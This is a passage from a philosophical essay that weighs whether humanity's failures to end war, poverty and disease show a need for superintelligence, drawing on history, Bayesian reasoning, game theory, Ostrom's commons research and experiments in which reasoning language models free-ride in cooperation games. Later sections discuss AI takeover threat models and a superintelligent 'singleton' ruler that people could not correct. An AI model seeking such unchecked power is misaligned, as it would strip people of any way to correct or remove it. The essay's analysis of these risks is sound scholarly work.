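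Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination protected people for years. The WHO began a much more expensive campaign against malaria in 1955 and gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969, partly because mosquitoes had become resistant to insecticides. Organisation and money were not enough to eradicate malaria, and the campaign might have succeeded with better science.

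### Two readings of the same history

Optimists can point out that human brains have hardly changed since 1800. Intelligence test scores rose during the twentieth century, but probably mostly because of schooling, nutrition and other things that people provided for themselves. Child mortality therefore fell from four in ten to under four in a hundred while biological intelligence stayed roughly constant, so the high rate in 1800 was not due to a fixed limit of the human brain.

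This reading relies on averages, which don't show disasters that nearly happened. Child mortality was falling in October 1962, and that year's figures don't reflect how close the Cuban missile crisis came to a nuclear war that would have ended the trend. Averages also hide who has been left out. According to UN IGME, the burden of child deaths is heaviest in sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of the extremely poor will live in sub-Saharan Africa or in conflict-affected places elsewhere.

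A pessimist would add that gains can reverse and that the knowledge behind them has also produced new ways to kill people. The Soviet Union, for example, proposed the smallpox eradication campaign and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, but it also developed the virus as a weapon. Because routine vaccination ended after eradication, most people alive today have no immunity, and an attack would be more dangerous now than in 1960.

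Progress seems to have slowed over the past decade, but pessimists tend to neglect the size of the gains. Child deaths are still falling, though more slowly, and no earlier century made nearly as much progress as the last one. Some dangers have also receded. Governments hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, though that is still more than enough for a catastrophe. The slowdown may be temporary, but if discoveries are becoming harder to make, the old pace may not return.

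Both sides usually leave out animals. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, and raise most of them in intensive farms. The growth that lifted people out of poverty also let them buy more meat. If suffering in chickens and pigs matters even a small fraction as much as the same suffering in people, it could outweigh much of the progress in human welfare. This is an odd failure for the track-record argument because it came from people wanting cheap meat, which human institutions were very good at providing.

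### How far the premise is true

Human societies have not achieved secure survival, and in one important way their situation has worsened. Humanity survived for roughly 300,000 years without the power to destroy itself, so its yearly risk of extinction from natural causes must have been low. Since 1945, people have added risks of their own, and no institution reliably keeps those risks low. Humanity may have survived eighty years with nuclear weapons partly by luck.

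Human societies have only partly overcome the evils that almost everyone condemns. Smallpox has been eradicated. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800 and is now illegal almost everywhere, though the International Labour Organization estimated that nearly 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Child deaths and extreme poverty have fallen a long way but have not ended. War between states had become uncommon but is now increasing. These gains, though incomplete, rule out the claim that human societies can't make progress on such problems.

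No society has come close to a near-best future, and an average score of about 7 out of 10 is well below the maximum even by people's own standards. But this is only weak evidence that humans can't achieve such a future. Unlike curing diseases, which people have attempted for thousands of years, they have never seriously tried to build the best world or even agreed on what it would be.

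## What past failure shows about future capacity

The track-record argument has two steps. The first is from this mixed history to the claim that people can't reach a good future by themselves, and the second is from that claim to the conclusion that they need something more intelligent. Both steps need support, because people often fail at things they could do, and someone who can't do something alone may need only ordinary help.

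### "Has not" and "cannot"

*Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (Estlund 2011) proposes that a person can do something if she would tend to succeed were she to try and not give up. In one example, Joe cares so little about his neighbour that he will certainly never try to help her, but he can still help her because he would tend to succeed if he tried. Someone who happens to draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack doesn't have the ability to draw it, because she would usually fail. On this test, neither a long run of failures nor a single success proves whether someone has an ability.

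The test is easy to apply to much of the tuberculosis problem. Governments could pay for the missing diagnostic tests and drugs, and they would probably succeed if they tried and kept trying. The test is harder to apply to war. Estlund says that a society can meet a standard only if each of its members can do their part, but that is a minimum condition. Every soldier in two opposing armies could put down his rifle, yet no soldier can make the others do it. So the world might be unable to end war even though each person could do their part.

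Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, thinks Estlund's test is good for deciding whom to blame but not for making plans. He discusses Estlund's earlier example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss. You could easily do it but almost certainly never will, so any plan that depends on it is a bad one. Carey also imagines campaigners against the death penalty who know that voters care more about its cost than about human dignity. The voters could respond to an appeal to dignity, and their indifference doesn't excuse them. But the campaigners can't remove that indifference by disapproving of it, so they should appeal to cost instead.

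"People can't make the world they want" could therefore mean that they would fail even if they tried hard, or only that they won't try hard. For tuberculosis, history supports the second claim much better than the first. If only the second is true, superintelligence isn't strictly required. The second claim can also be self-fulfilling. Carey warns that overly pessimistic forecasts can steer people away from better outcomes, especially unprecedented ones. If every government assumes that a treaty will fail, none will put much effort into negotiating it.

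### Rival explanations

Even a real inability could have many causes. Each of the usual explanations leads one to expect something different.

| Explanation of failure | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Results keep improving, and places that started earlier are further ahead |
| Scarce resources | Rich places succeed, and poor places succeed once they have the money |
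| Conflicting aims | Both sides understand a proposed solution, and one rejects it because it would lose |
| Lack of will | The means are cheap and available, and people act quickly once a scandal or campaign makes them care |
| Bad incentives | The same people behave differently when someone changes the rewards and penalties |
| Ignorance | The problem shrinks soon after a discovery that ordinary people can apply |
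| Limited intelligence | Abler people do better with the same information, money and motives, and even the ablest get stuck |

Most failures have several causes. The failure to eradicate smallpox fits "ignorance" until someone worked out how to freeze-dry the vaccine in bulk, and mostly "resources" and "will" after that. Alzheimer's disease, which is on Hassabis's list, is a better example of a failure caused by limited intelligence. Almost everybody wants a cure, one would be very profitable, and very able people have worked on it for decades with modest results. But some of the delay comes from the disease itself, which develops so slowly that trials take years.

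Ignorance and limited intelligence are easy to confuse. People are merely ignorant if they lack a fact they could find with more work. Their intelligence is the limit if they would never find the fact, or couldn't use it if told. A smarter mind would help in both cases by finding the fact sooner, but would be required only in the second.

When even the best people fail at a task, an existing example can sometimes show that it is possible. Birds showed that heavy things could fly long before anybody built an aeroplane. Nobody has a comparable example of a large society whose members all think it is close to ideal.

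Even if people cannot do something now, it doesn't follow that they need superhuman intelligence to do it. Someone who can't carry a piano upstairs may only need three friends or a hoist, and if the piano is wider than the staircase, being stronger won't help. On his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects the belief that an explosion of superintelligence could solve most problems, and says that intelligence is only one factor in progress. He also argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. That seems too strong if a machine is far ahead on almost all of them. But his point about progress is enough to show that failure alone doesn't establish a need for superintelligence.

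### How much "not yet" should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much the lack of success so far should matter. Suppose someone starts with even odds that human institutions can achieve some goal, and the evidence is that they haven't achieved it yet. If they can't achieve it, the probability of seeing no success so far is 1. If they can, that probability depends on how quickly they should have succeeded.

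Suppose success was always likely to be slow, so that "not yet" had a probability of 0.9 even if institutions can suffice. The new probability that they can suffice is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 / 0.95 ≈ 0.47.

The history has hardly changed anything. Now suppose that capable institutions would probably have succeeded by now, so that "not yet" had a probability of only 0.3. The result is

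(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23.

That is a large drop, but it still leaves nearly one chance in four. To get down to 5%, one would have to think capable institutions had about a 95% chance of finishing the job by now. Someone who instead started at 0.8 and accepted the figure of 0.3 would end up at about 0.55.

People can reasonably disagree about what the same history shows because they disagree about how fast success should have come. Part of that disagreement is about when to start counting. Suppose capable institutions have a one in ten chance of reaching a goal in any given century. The probability that they have not yet reached it is 0.9 after one century and takes more than eleven centuries to fall to 0.3. But if one counts from the first states, about five thousand years ago, it is around 0.005, and the argument from past failure looks overwhelming.

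For tuberculosis, we should probably count failures only from the 1940s, when researchers found the first effective drug. For world peace, we might count from 1920, when the League of Nations became the first worldwide organisation meant to prevent war. A supporter of the track-record argument could object that taking until 1920 to set up such a body was itself a failure, and this objection has some merit. The chance of success per century also can't have been constant. The last hundred years had far more people, money and schooling than any earlier century, so a failure in that time is stronger evidence than a failure in the Bronze Age.

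"Not yet" also leaves out partial success. Child mortality has fallen by about nine tenths since 1800. Suppose progress on this scale is twice as likely if institutions can eventually solve the remaining problems as it is if they can't. Then this progress doubles the odds that they can, which raises a probability of 0.23 to about 0.38 and one of 0.47 to about 0.64. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but the calculation shows that anyone arguing from past failure has to explain why people should have solved these problems by now, as well as list the ones that remain unsolved.

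### Flight and the abolition of slavery

People wanted to fly for thousands of years before anyone managed it in a powered aeroplane. In October 1903 the New York Times guessed in an editorial that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. Orville and Wilbur Wright flew one that December. Wilbur himself had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for another fifty years. The Wrights had much the same kind of brain as an ancient Greek, but they also had a light petrol engine, the published results of earlier glider pilots, and a home-made wind tunnel in which they tested about two hundred wing shapes.

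Flight shows that humans can succeed after failing for a very long time, without any change in the species. But it is a poor model for ending war, because one small team could build a working airplane, nobody was fighting to stop them, and one flight was enough to show that it worked. Peace has to last, and all the powerful parties have to keep it.

People also choose these examples because they ended well. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold by chemistry, and neither they nor later chemists succeeded. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on AI as a global risk, similarly warns that history books concentrate on the political movements that had an impact and neglect the vast majority that came to nothing.

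The abolition of legal slavery is a closer parallel, since it required many people to give up something profitable. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' summary of work by the historian Christopher Brown, some form of slavery was fundamental to societies from classical Greece to China. Some people questioned it and enslaved people periodically attacked it, but there was no lasting moral campaign against it until the British movement of the 1700s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the timing of that movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The thousands of years of slavery before then were therefore poor evidence that people would never abolish it.

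Historians have long argued over whether economic change or Enlightenment ideas had already doomed slavery, or whether it would have lasted for generations without the abolitionists, according to HistPhil (2023), a blog on the history of philanthropy. Most recent scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. One reason to think so, according to 80,000 Hours, is that a persistent effort to ban slavery got going only once.

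The history of abolition supports both sides. If abolition depended on unusual circumstances, people were able to achieve it but might easily never have done so, which makes it a little like drawing the jack of hearts by luck. Yet the ban eventually spread to the whole world, through countries with very different economies and governments, and luck alone doesn't explain that well. For most of the preceding millennia, nobody ran a lasting campaign, so by Estlund's test those years are weak evidence about ability. A critic could answer that failing to think of a campaign for several thousand years is itself a limitation, and that a wiser species would have started sooner.

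The parallel is also limited because goals that depend on what everyone does may be much harder to achieve than those a parliament can achieve by passing a law. Governments abolished slavery by changing the law, but people still hold millions of others in forced labour.

### The parity objection

If people organise themselves as badly as the track-record argument claims, it isn't clear why they would do any better at building and governing a superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2025) describes a version of this problem in *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, a talk he gave in Beijing. He says he routinely asks the people who lead AI development why they are moving so fast despite the risks, and almost all of them reply that they can't trust their competitors to slow down. When he then asks whether they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are developing, the same people say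 yes.

Harari thinks it is backwards to trust AI more than rival companies. People have almost no experience with AI, but they have thousands of years of experience with one another and have gone from living in bands of a few dozen to cooperating in nations of over a billion. A developer could reply that he chooses an AI's aims and can test it, but can't do either with a rival company. Harari answers that a system able to learn can change in ways its designers didn't foresee.

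The objection applies to competence as well as trust. Building superintelligence safely probably requires rivals to hold back, governments to understand what they are regulating, and rules to survive a change of leader, all of which people supposedly can't manage. Someone who lowers his confidence in institutions from 0.5 to 0.23 because of history must also lower his confidence in AI governance or explain why that task is different. *Plan B for Strong AI* (Bess, 2020), a book on controlling advanced AI, includes a chapter, subtitled "where every solution stumbles", on the international side of the problem. The book sets out incremental steps toward a new global framework on a path to 2100. If AI far smarter than people arrives in the next ten years, much of that framework would come too late.

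It doesn't follow that human institutions will be enough, since both routes to a good future could fail. Critics of AI also tend to ignore the converse of the objection, which is that if people can reform the world's institutions well enough to end war and poverty, they can probably govern a new technology too. Someone who is optimistic about treaties but thinks governing AI is hopeless also has to explain why the two cases differ.

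### Whether one technical success is enough

The best reply is that building one safe superintelligence may be easier than reforming every institution. Yudkowsky calls a plan "majoritarian" if it needs most people to cooperate and "local" if a small group can carry it out. He notes that raising a hundred million dollars is difficult but vastly easier than achieving global political change. In his first-mover scenario, the outcome depends mainly on whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence. Somebody would then have to get AI right in one place and at one time, and people could use that AI to help with later problems.

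History partly supports this reply. Small technical teams have a much better record than worldwide reforms. Freeze-dried smallpox vaccine, for example, existed well over a decade before governments paid for a serious campaign to use it. So pessimism about treaties is consistent with optimism about engineering.

But engineers owe much of that record to second chances. The glider pilot Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and the Wrights learned from his work. Yudkowsky says that in the first-mover scenario somebody must succeed on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard, and he calls this an extremely difficult technical challenge. Experts sometimes do succeed at something difficult on the first try. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, although an earlier crew had rehearsed the descent to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. In 1954, though,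 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The reply also doesn't get rid of rivalry. A careful team has to finish before the careless ones, so either its rivals hold back or it has to hurry. If being first doesn't give a team a decisive advantage, and one bad system can cause a catastrophe, every team has to be careful. Yudkowsky thinks a plan that needs everyone to comply is impossible.

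Technical success wouldn't solve the political problems either. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) expects superintelligence to bring many political challenges as well as opportunities. A machine that does exactly what its owners intend could make them more powerful than any government, and everybody else would have to trust them. The essay *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that even if AI improves gradually and things go fairly well at first, ordinary people and most of their interests will probably die out within decades unless the safeguards are perfect. The essay presents this as a moderately confident guess, and perfection is a very demanding condition. But if the argument is even partly right, initial success won't be enough to protect people.

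Holden Karnofsky's essay *Success without dignity* is more hopeful. He thinks there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem hardly grows. If so, people don't have to fix their institutions before AI arrives, and the parity objection is somewhat weaker. One reader was unconvinced, because people don't seem to be getting any better at dealing with the side effects of new technology. The reader's examples include social media and the food industry's part in obesity. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is one counterexample. A nontrivial chance of avoiding disaster is a reason not to despair if someone builds superintelligence, but it is a much weaker reason to build it.

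The reply therefore works only if one careful team has a long lead, gets the design right without a full-scale trial, and then uses its power well. That could happen, but the last condition depends on human character, which people who make the track-record argument usually begin by criticizing.

### What the inference does establish

History supports the forecast that existing institutions will keep working at about their present pace and leave much undone for decades, including some inexpensive things that nearly everyone wants. Anyone who expects them to do better needs to explain what will change.

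Past failure is also some evidence about ability, though its strength depends on the goal. The evidence is strongest where many people have tried for a long time with money and broad agreement, as with Alzheimer's disease. It is weak for diseases that people can already cure and for the near-best future, which nobody has seriously tried to reach. For lasting peace it falls in between, because governments have tried to secure peace for over a century while also preparing for war.

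The record of past failures can't by itself show that limited intelligence caused them, because every society in it was human and there is no superhuman society to compare them with. But people and groups differ widely in ability. If limited intelligence explains why they fail to cooperate, the more intelligent ones should cooperate better when they face the same incentives.

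## Whether coordination fails for want of intelligence

*Meditations on Moloch* (Scott Alexander, 2014), the best-known essay on why people fail to cooperate, attributes very little of this failure to stupidity. It describes fourteen situations in which each party follows its own incentives and all of them get a result they like less than another available one. Writers call this a coordination failure, or a multipolar trap.

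One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm could make $1,000 a month, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so they all make nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each makes $700. But an owner who switches his filter off makes $999, because he saves the $300 and bears only $1 of the damage. His neighbours notice and switch theirs off too. Arms races are similar, because a country that disarms alone risks invasion.

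Alexander denies that people are short of ideas. "Any human with above room temperature IQ can design a utopia," he writes. He suggests, for example, a world where every army is half its present size and one where hospitals can read each other's records. Hardly anyone opposes these things, but nobody inside the system has an incentive to go first. If he is right, premise 3 of the track-record argument, that the failures are due to a limit of human intelligence, is false for a large class of failures.

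He may overstate how easy the design is. Anyone can wish for armies half the size, but devising inspections that would catch a government hiding the troops it had agreed to disband takes a good deal of intelligence.

Alexander thinks four things have kept the traps from ruining everything. The first is spare resources, which let people do things that don't help them compete. The second is physical limits, such as the need for sleep. The third is that some competitions reward serving people, since companies need customers and politicians need votes. The fourth is coordination, meaning enforced agreements. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Machines don't sleep, for instance, and companies that need neither human workers nor human customers would have no reason to please people. He doubts coordination will be strong enough to make up for this. A well-run country couldn't save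 itself by opting out, because it would still have to compete with everyone outside.

His answer is a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and can permanently suppress every competitor. Bostrom calls such a ruler a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any rival's challenge.

The argument is that coordination fails because of people's incentives, and that fixing it requires the power to make them cooperate. The Gardener would clean up the lake by forcing the owners to run their filters, which an ordinary government inspector could also do. Superhuman intelligence comes into the argument as a way to gain that power over the whole world.

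### What a clever player can and can't change

Game theorists study these traps with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player more whether the other cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so in a single round a selfish player would defect, however intelligent they were.

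Repetition can change the answer. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ, which economists call the discount factor, that the same two people play again. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. A player who keeps cooperating expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5.

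| Chance of another round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

The calculation depends on the payoffs and on how likely the players are to meet again, not on their intelligence. But even when δ is 0.9, two players who expect each other to defect will go on defecting, because neither gains by cooperating alone. More intelligent players might start cooperating more often and stop by mistake less often. Intelligence can also hurt cooperation when both players know which round is the last. They have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and a player who follows this reasoning back to the first round will defect from the start.

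Coordination is harder in larger groups. Suppose ten people have £10 each and can put it into a pot, which a banker triples and divides equally among all ten. Each person ends up with £30 if everybody contributes and £10 if nobody does. But a person who puts in £10 gets only £3 of it back after the tripling and division, so contributing costs them £7 whatever the others do. If one person keeps their £10 and the rest contribute, that person ends up with £37 and the other nine with £27 each.

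If the game repeats and everyone stops contributing permanently once one person does, contributing is the better choice whenever δ is at least 7/27, or about 0.26. This threshold is lower than the one for the two players above, but the arrangement is fragile. If each person has a 1% chance per round of accidentally failing to contribute, two people can expect to last about fifty rounds before somebody slips, and ten people only about ten. Players who make fewer mistakes would last longer. A fine of £8 for not contributing would be simpler, because a selfish person would then contribute even in a single round, whatever their intelligence. But somebody has to collect the fine, which is the difficult part in most real traps.

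### Experiments with people

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested whether more intelligent people cooperate better in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. University students in Britain took an intelligence test, then returned two days later to play. The experimenters put high and low scorers in separate sessions without telling them why. Players got a new partner each time a game ended, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 students took part.

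Both groups began by cooperating about equally often. The high scorers' cooperation rate rose to between 80% and 90%, while the low scorers' stayed at about 40%. The low scorers were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated, which won them two points but often lost them far more later. Both groups gave similar answers when the experimenters asked about their motives, so the low scorers didn't seem to be less kind. Proto and colleagues think the low scorers more often failed to stick to a good strategy when a quick gain tempted them. In mixed sessions, cooperation rose among both high and low scorers. By one estimate, a student of any given ability earned about three points less per round in a low-scoring session than in a mixed one.

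This is good evidence that intelligence can help people cooperate, but the effect depended on the rules. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little, except in one high-scoring session. By the same calculation as before, players can do better by cooperating in this game whenever that chance is at least 8%, so most of the high-scoring students also missed a better outcome that was available. In two other games, where nobody could gain in the short run by abandoning a good arrangement, the two groups did about equally well.

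The students also differed far less in ability from one another than any of them would from a superintelligence, and a large gap may itself make cooperation harder. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because players put less trust in partners less intelligent than themselves. A superintelligence would know from the start that the people it dealt with were less intelligent.

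### Experiments with language models

Language models let researchers change how much reasoning goes into a decision while keeping the game the same. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models that answer straight away with "reasoning" models that first work through a problem in steps. In a single round of a four-player game, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed to a shared pot in 96 of 100 trials, while its reasoning model o1 did so in only 20. Prompting GPT-4o to work through five or six steps also cut its cooperation rate by about 60%. The gap was even larger for Google's models, with the standard model contributing in all 100 trials and the reasoning model in 2.

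More reasoning didn't always have this effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended reasoning and 93 with it, so how a company trains its models may matter as much as how long they reason. In a single round, a selfish player earns more by defecting, and o1 may simply have worked that out when GPT-4o didn't.

The results of the repeated games are more worrying. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points per player, while groups of four o1 players averaged only 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

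*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added enforcement. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds, and in each round every copy could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without these powers. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment with a similar design. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4. The average contribution of a third model, o3-mini, rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at its highest. But its earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round to 37.0, less than the 40 it would have earned if no copy had contributed or punished. The likely reason is punishment, which cost the punisher one token and the target three.

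All these models are now old. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones on four kinds of dilemma. In single rounds all six defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning. The study then tried four remedies: repeating the game with the same partner, showing players their new partners' past behaviour, letting players delegate the decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts to pay each other depending on what they did. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition worked much less well when partners changed. The study also simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, and under the four remedies this made cooperation more frequent. In single rounds without the remedies, one would expect such selection to favour defectors.

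The remedies changed the rules. They didn't need to make the models more intelligent, or kinder, since the models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly self-interested. But the experimenters supplied trustworthy mediators and contracts that were always enforced, and governments often have neither.

### Proof, promises and bargains

Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, claim that most coordination problems can be solved by being smarter. The experiment with students partly supports this for cases where the rules already reward cooperation. A bolder claim is that very intelligent parties could change the rules for themselves. They might be better at checking what others are doing, making binding promises, and finding bargains that people miss.

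War is a good test of this idea. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning it, and a war would inflict losses of 20 on each. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 30. Fearon gave two main reasons why they might still fight.

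One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff about both. A cleverer state might see through the bluff, but a cleverer rival would also bluff better, and it isn't obvious who would gain the advantage. Inspections that both sides accept are more promising because they don't depend on outwitting anybody.

The other reason is that states often can't commit themselves to keeping a promise. Suppose one of the two will soon be strong enough to win four wars in five. Its rival could then expect only 20 − 20 = 0 from fighting, and would have to accept almost any terms. Because the rising state could later abandon an even division agreed today, the declining state may choose to fight now, for an expected 30. A lasting even division would give each of them 50, but the two governments may have no way to guarantee one, even if they understand all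 this perfectly.

Computer programs may have an advantage in coordination. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's code before they act. If both players submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against any other program, both cooperate. Neither player would gain by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that such programs can sustain in one round outcomes that usually require repeated play.

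This has been harder in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament, analysing other programs was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models may do better, since in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) they wrote programs that read an opponent's code and adapted to it. But each side also has to know that the code it reads is the code that will run, and today's most capable AI systems consist mainly of billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program.

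If these problems have solutions, AI systems might settle disputes that people can't. Their advantage would come more from transparency than from intelligence. Tennenholtz's program is simple enough for a beginner to write, but others can read its code. Even the most brilliant diplomat can't show anyone how she will decide what to do next year. People could also use such programs by delegating particular decisions to them.

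Some bargains would still fail however well everyone reasoned. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. They proved that, if either of them might value the object more, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer does. The seller gains by overstating the object's value and the buyer by understating it, and sometimes they misstate it by too much and lose the deal.

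Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from £0 to £10,000. The best possible procedure then completes the sale only when the buyer's value is at least £2,500 above the seller's. It loses 7 out of every 16 worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the loss is about 16% of the possible benefit. The proof assumes that both parties calculate perfectly, so better calculation can't recover those deals, though more information could. A superintelligence that could tell exactly what the buyer would pay wouldn't miss any worthwhile sales, but it could also charge him nearly that much.

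### How people have escaped some traps

Some groups of ordinary people have solved problems like that of the fish farms. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 said that nobody could graze more cows on the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. It was an easy rule to check. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, compared Törbel with other shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries. She found eight features that the lasting ones tended to have:

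1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The users watch over the resource themselves, or the monitors answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets the users make their own rules.
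8. In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

Several of these features address weaknesses in the games above. Monitoring makes it harder to free-ride, and small first penalties mean that one mistake doesn't end cooperation for everyone. Ostrom also described fisheries and irrigation systems where the users had failed. She traced the failures to the absence of several of these features, not to less intelligent users. Limited intelligence is therefore a poor explanation of why some groups fail to manage resources of this kind.

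It is much less clear that the world as a whole could do the same. Ostrom's cases involved at most about fifteen thousand people, who often knew one another and expected their children to stay. Many of them could also turn to courts. In a reply to Alexander, the blog Nintil proposes cleaning up his lake with a contract that courts would enforce. All thousand owners agree to run their filters, and the contract takes effect only if everyone signs. An owner who signs can expect to make $700 a month, while one who refuses makes nothing because the lake stays dirty. Once the contract is in force, a court fines anybody who cheats. An owner could still demand payment for his signature, and Nintil leaves that to the courts too. This solution would be hard to apply between countries, because no court can reliably compel the powerful ones.

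The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, managed without one. The chemicals that damage the ozone layer were useful in refrigerators and spray cans, and a country that gave them up alone would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with everyone. The treaty therefore banned its members from trading in these chemicals with countries outside it, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Rather like the contract for the lake, it took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also agreed on a fund to cover those countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every country in the United Nations has now ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally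 covered.

Intelligence was important to this success, but it was the ordinary human intelligence of chemists and diplomats. Chemists discovered the danger in 1974, and others developed substitutes that made cooperation cheaper. Hassabis hopes technology will do the same for climate cooperation.

The ozone treaty was also an easier case than climate change. A few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, whereas nearly every business uses fossil fuels. Refusing to trade with a large economy over its emissions would hurt the countries that refused. These are reasons to expect slower progress on climate change, and cleverer negotiators would face the same obstacles.

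### One ruler or many

The case for a singleton is strongest where partial agreements aren't enough. A treaty among most countries did a lot of good for the ozone layer, but such a treaty might do little against a weapon that any one country could use to kill everybody. Bostrom has argued that some future invention might be so dangerous that only far stronger global governance could contain it. A singleton could also end arms races, because it would have no rivals.

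A power that could enforce coordination wouldn't have to be an AI, or even particularly intelligent, provided that it was strong enough and wanted the right things. Alexander considers monarchy because a king with no rivals doesn't have to sacrifice anything to compete. He notes that the king might turn out to be a Stalin, and that foreign competition would remain. Some of his readers objected that kings also face competition at home, because they have to keep happy the generals and officials they depend on, who might otherwise replace them.

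An AI ruler with machines for soldiers and officials might be free of this pressure. It would come closer than any king to what Alexander wants, but people would also lose one of the few ways they have had to remove a bad ruler. If its designers had given it slightly wrong aims, nobody could correct the mistake.

In his reply, the economist Robin Hanson says he thinks Alexander is too afraid of competition. Competition has shaped life for four billion years, he says, and it hasn't destroyed everything of value. He thinks the lives of creatures with brains have, on average, been worth living. He also worries that a single world system could rot or destroy itself, because competition at the largest scale has so far been the only robust remedy for that. Such a system might also stop people from settling distant places, because they would be harder to control. Hanson accepts that a gamble on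 one AI ruler could make sense if every alternative were almost worthless, but he doesn't think they are.

The danger of decay is a serious objection, because a failing company or country usually has rivals that people can copy or move to, and a singleton has none. The historical part of Hanson's reply is weaker. Most wild animals die young, often painfully, so it is far from obvious that their lives have been good on average. States have competed with nuclear weapons for only about eighty years, too short a time to show whether they can do so safely for another thousand. Hanson is also willing to let competition change his descendants' values a good deal. Someone who cares more about keeping present values will find the long-run risk worse than he does.

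Hanson recommends experiments instead of a ruler. He says that people have already thought of plausible solutions to most problems and mainly need to try them on a small scale, so that success can persuade others. This approach suits hospital records, since a few hospitals can adopt a shared system and show that it works. Disarmament is harder to test this way because a country that disarms alone may not survive, but governments could still test the inspections that a disarmament treaty would need.

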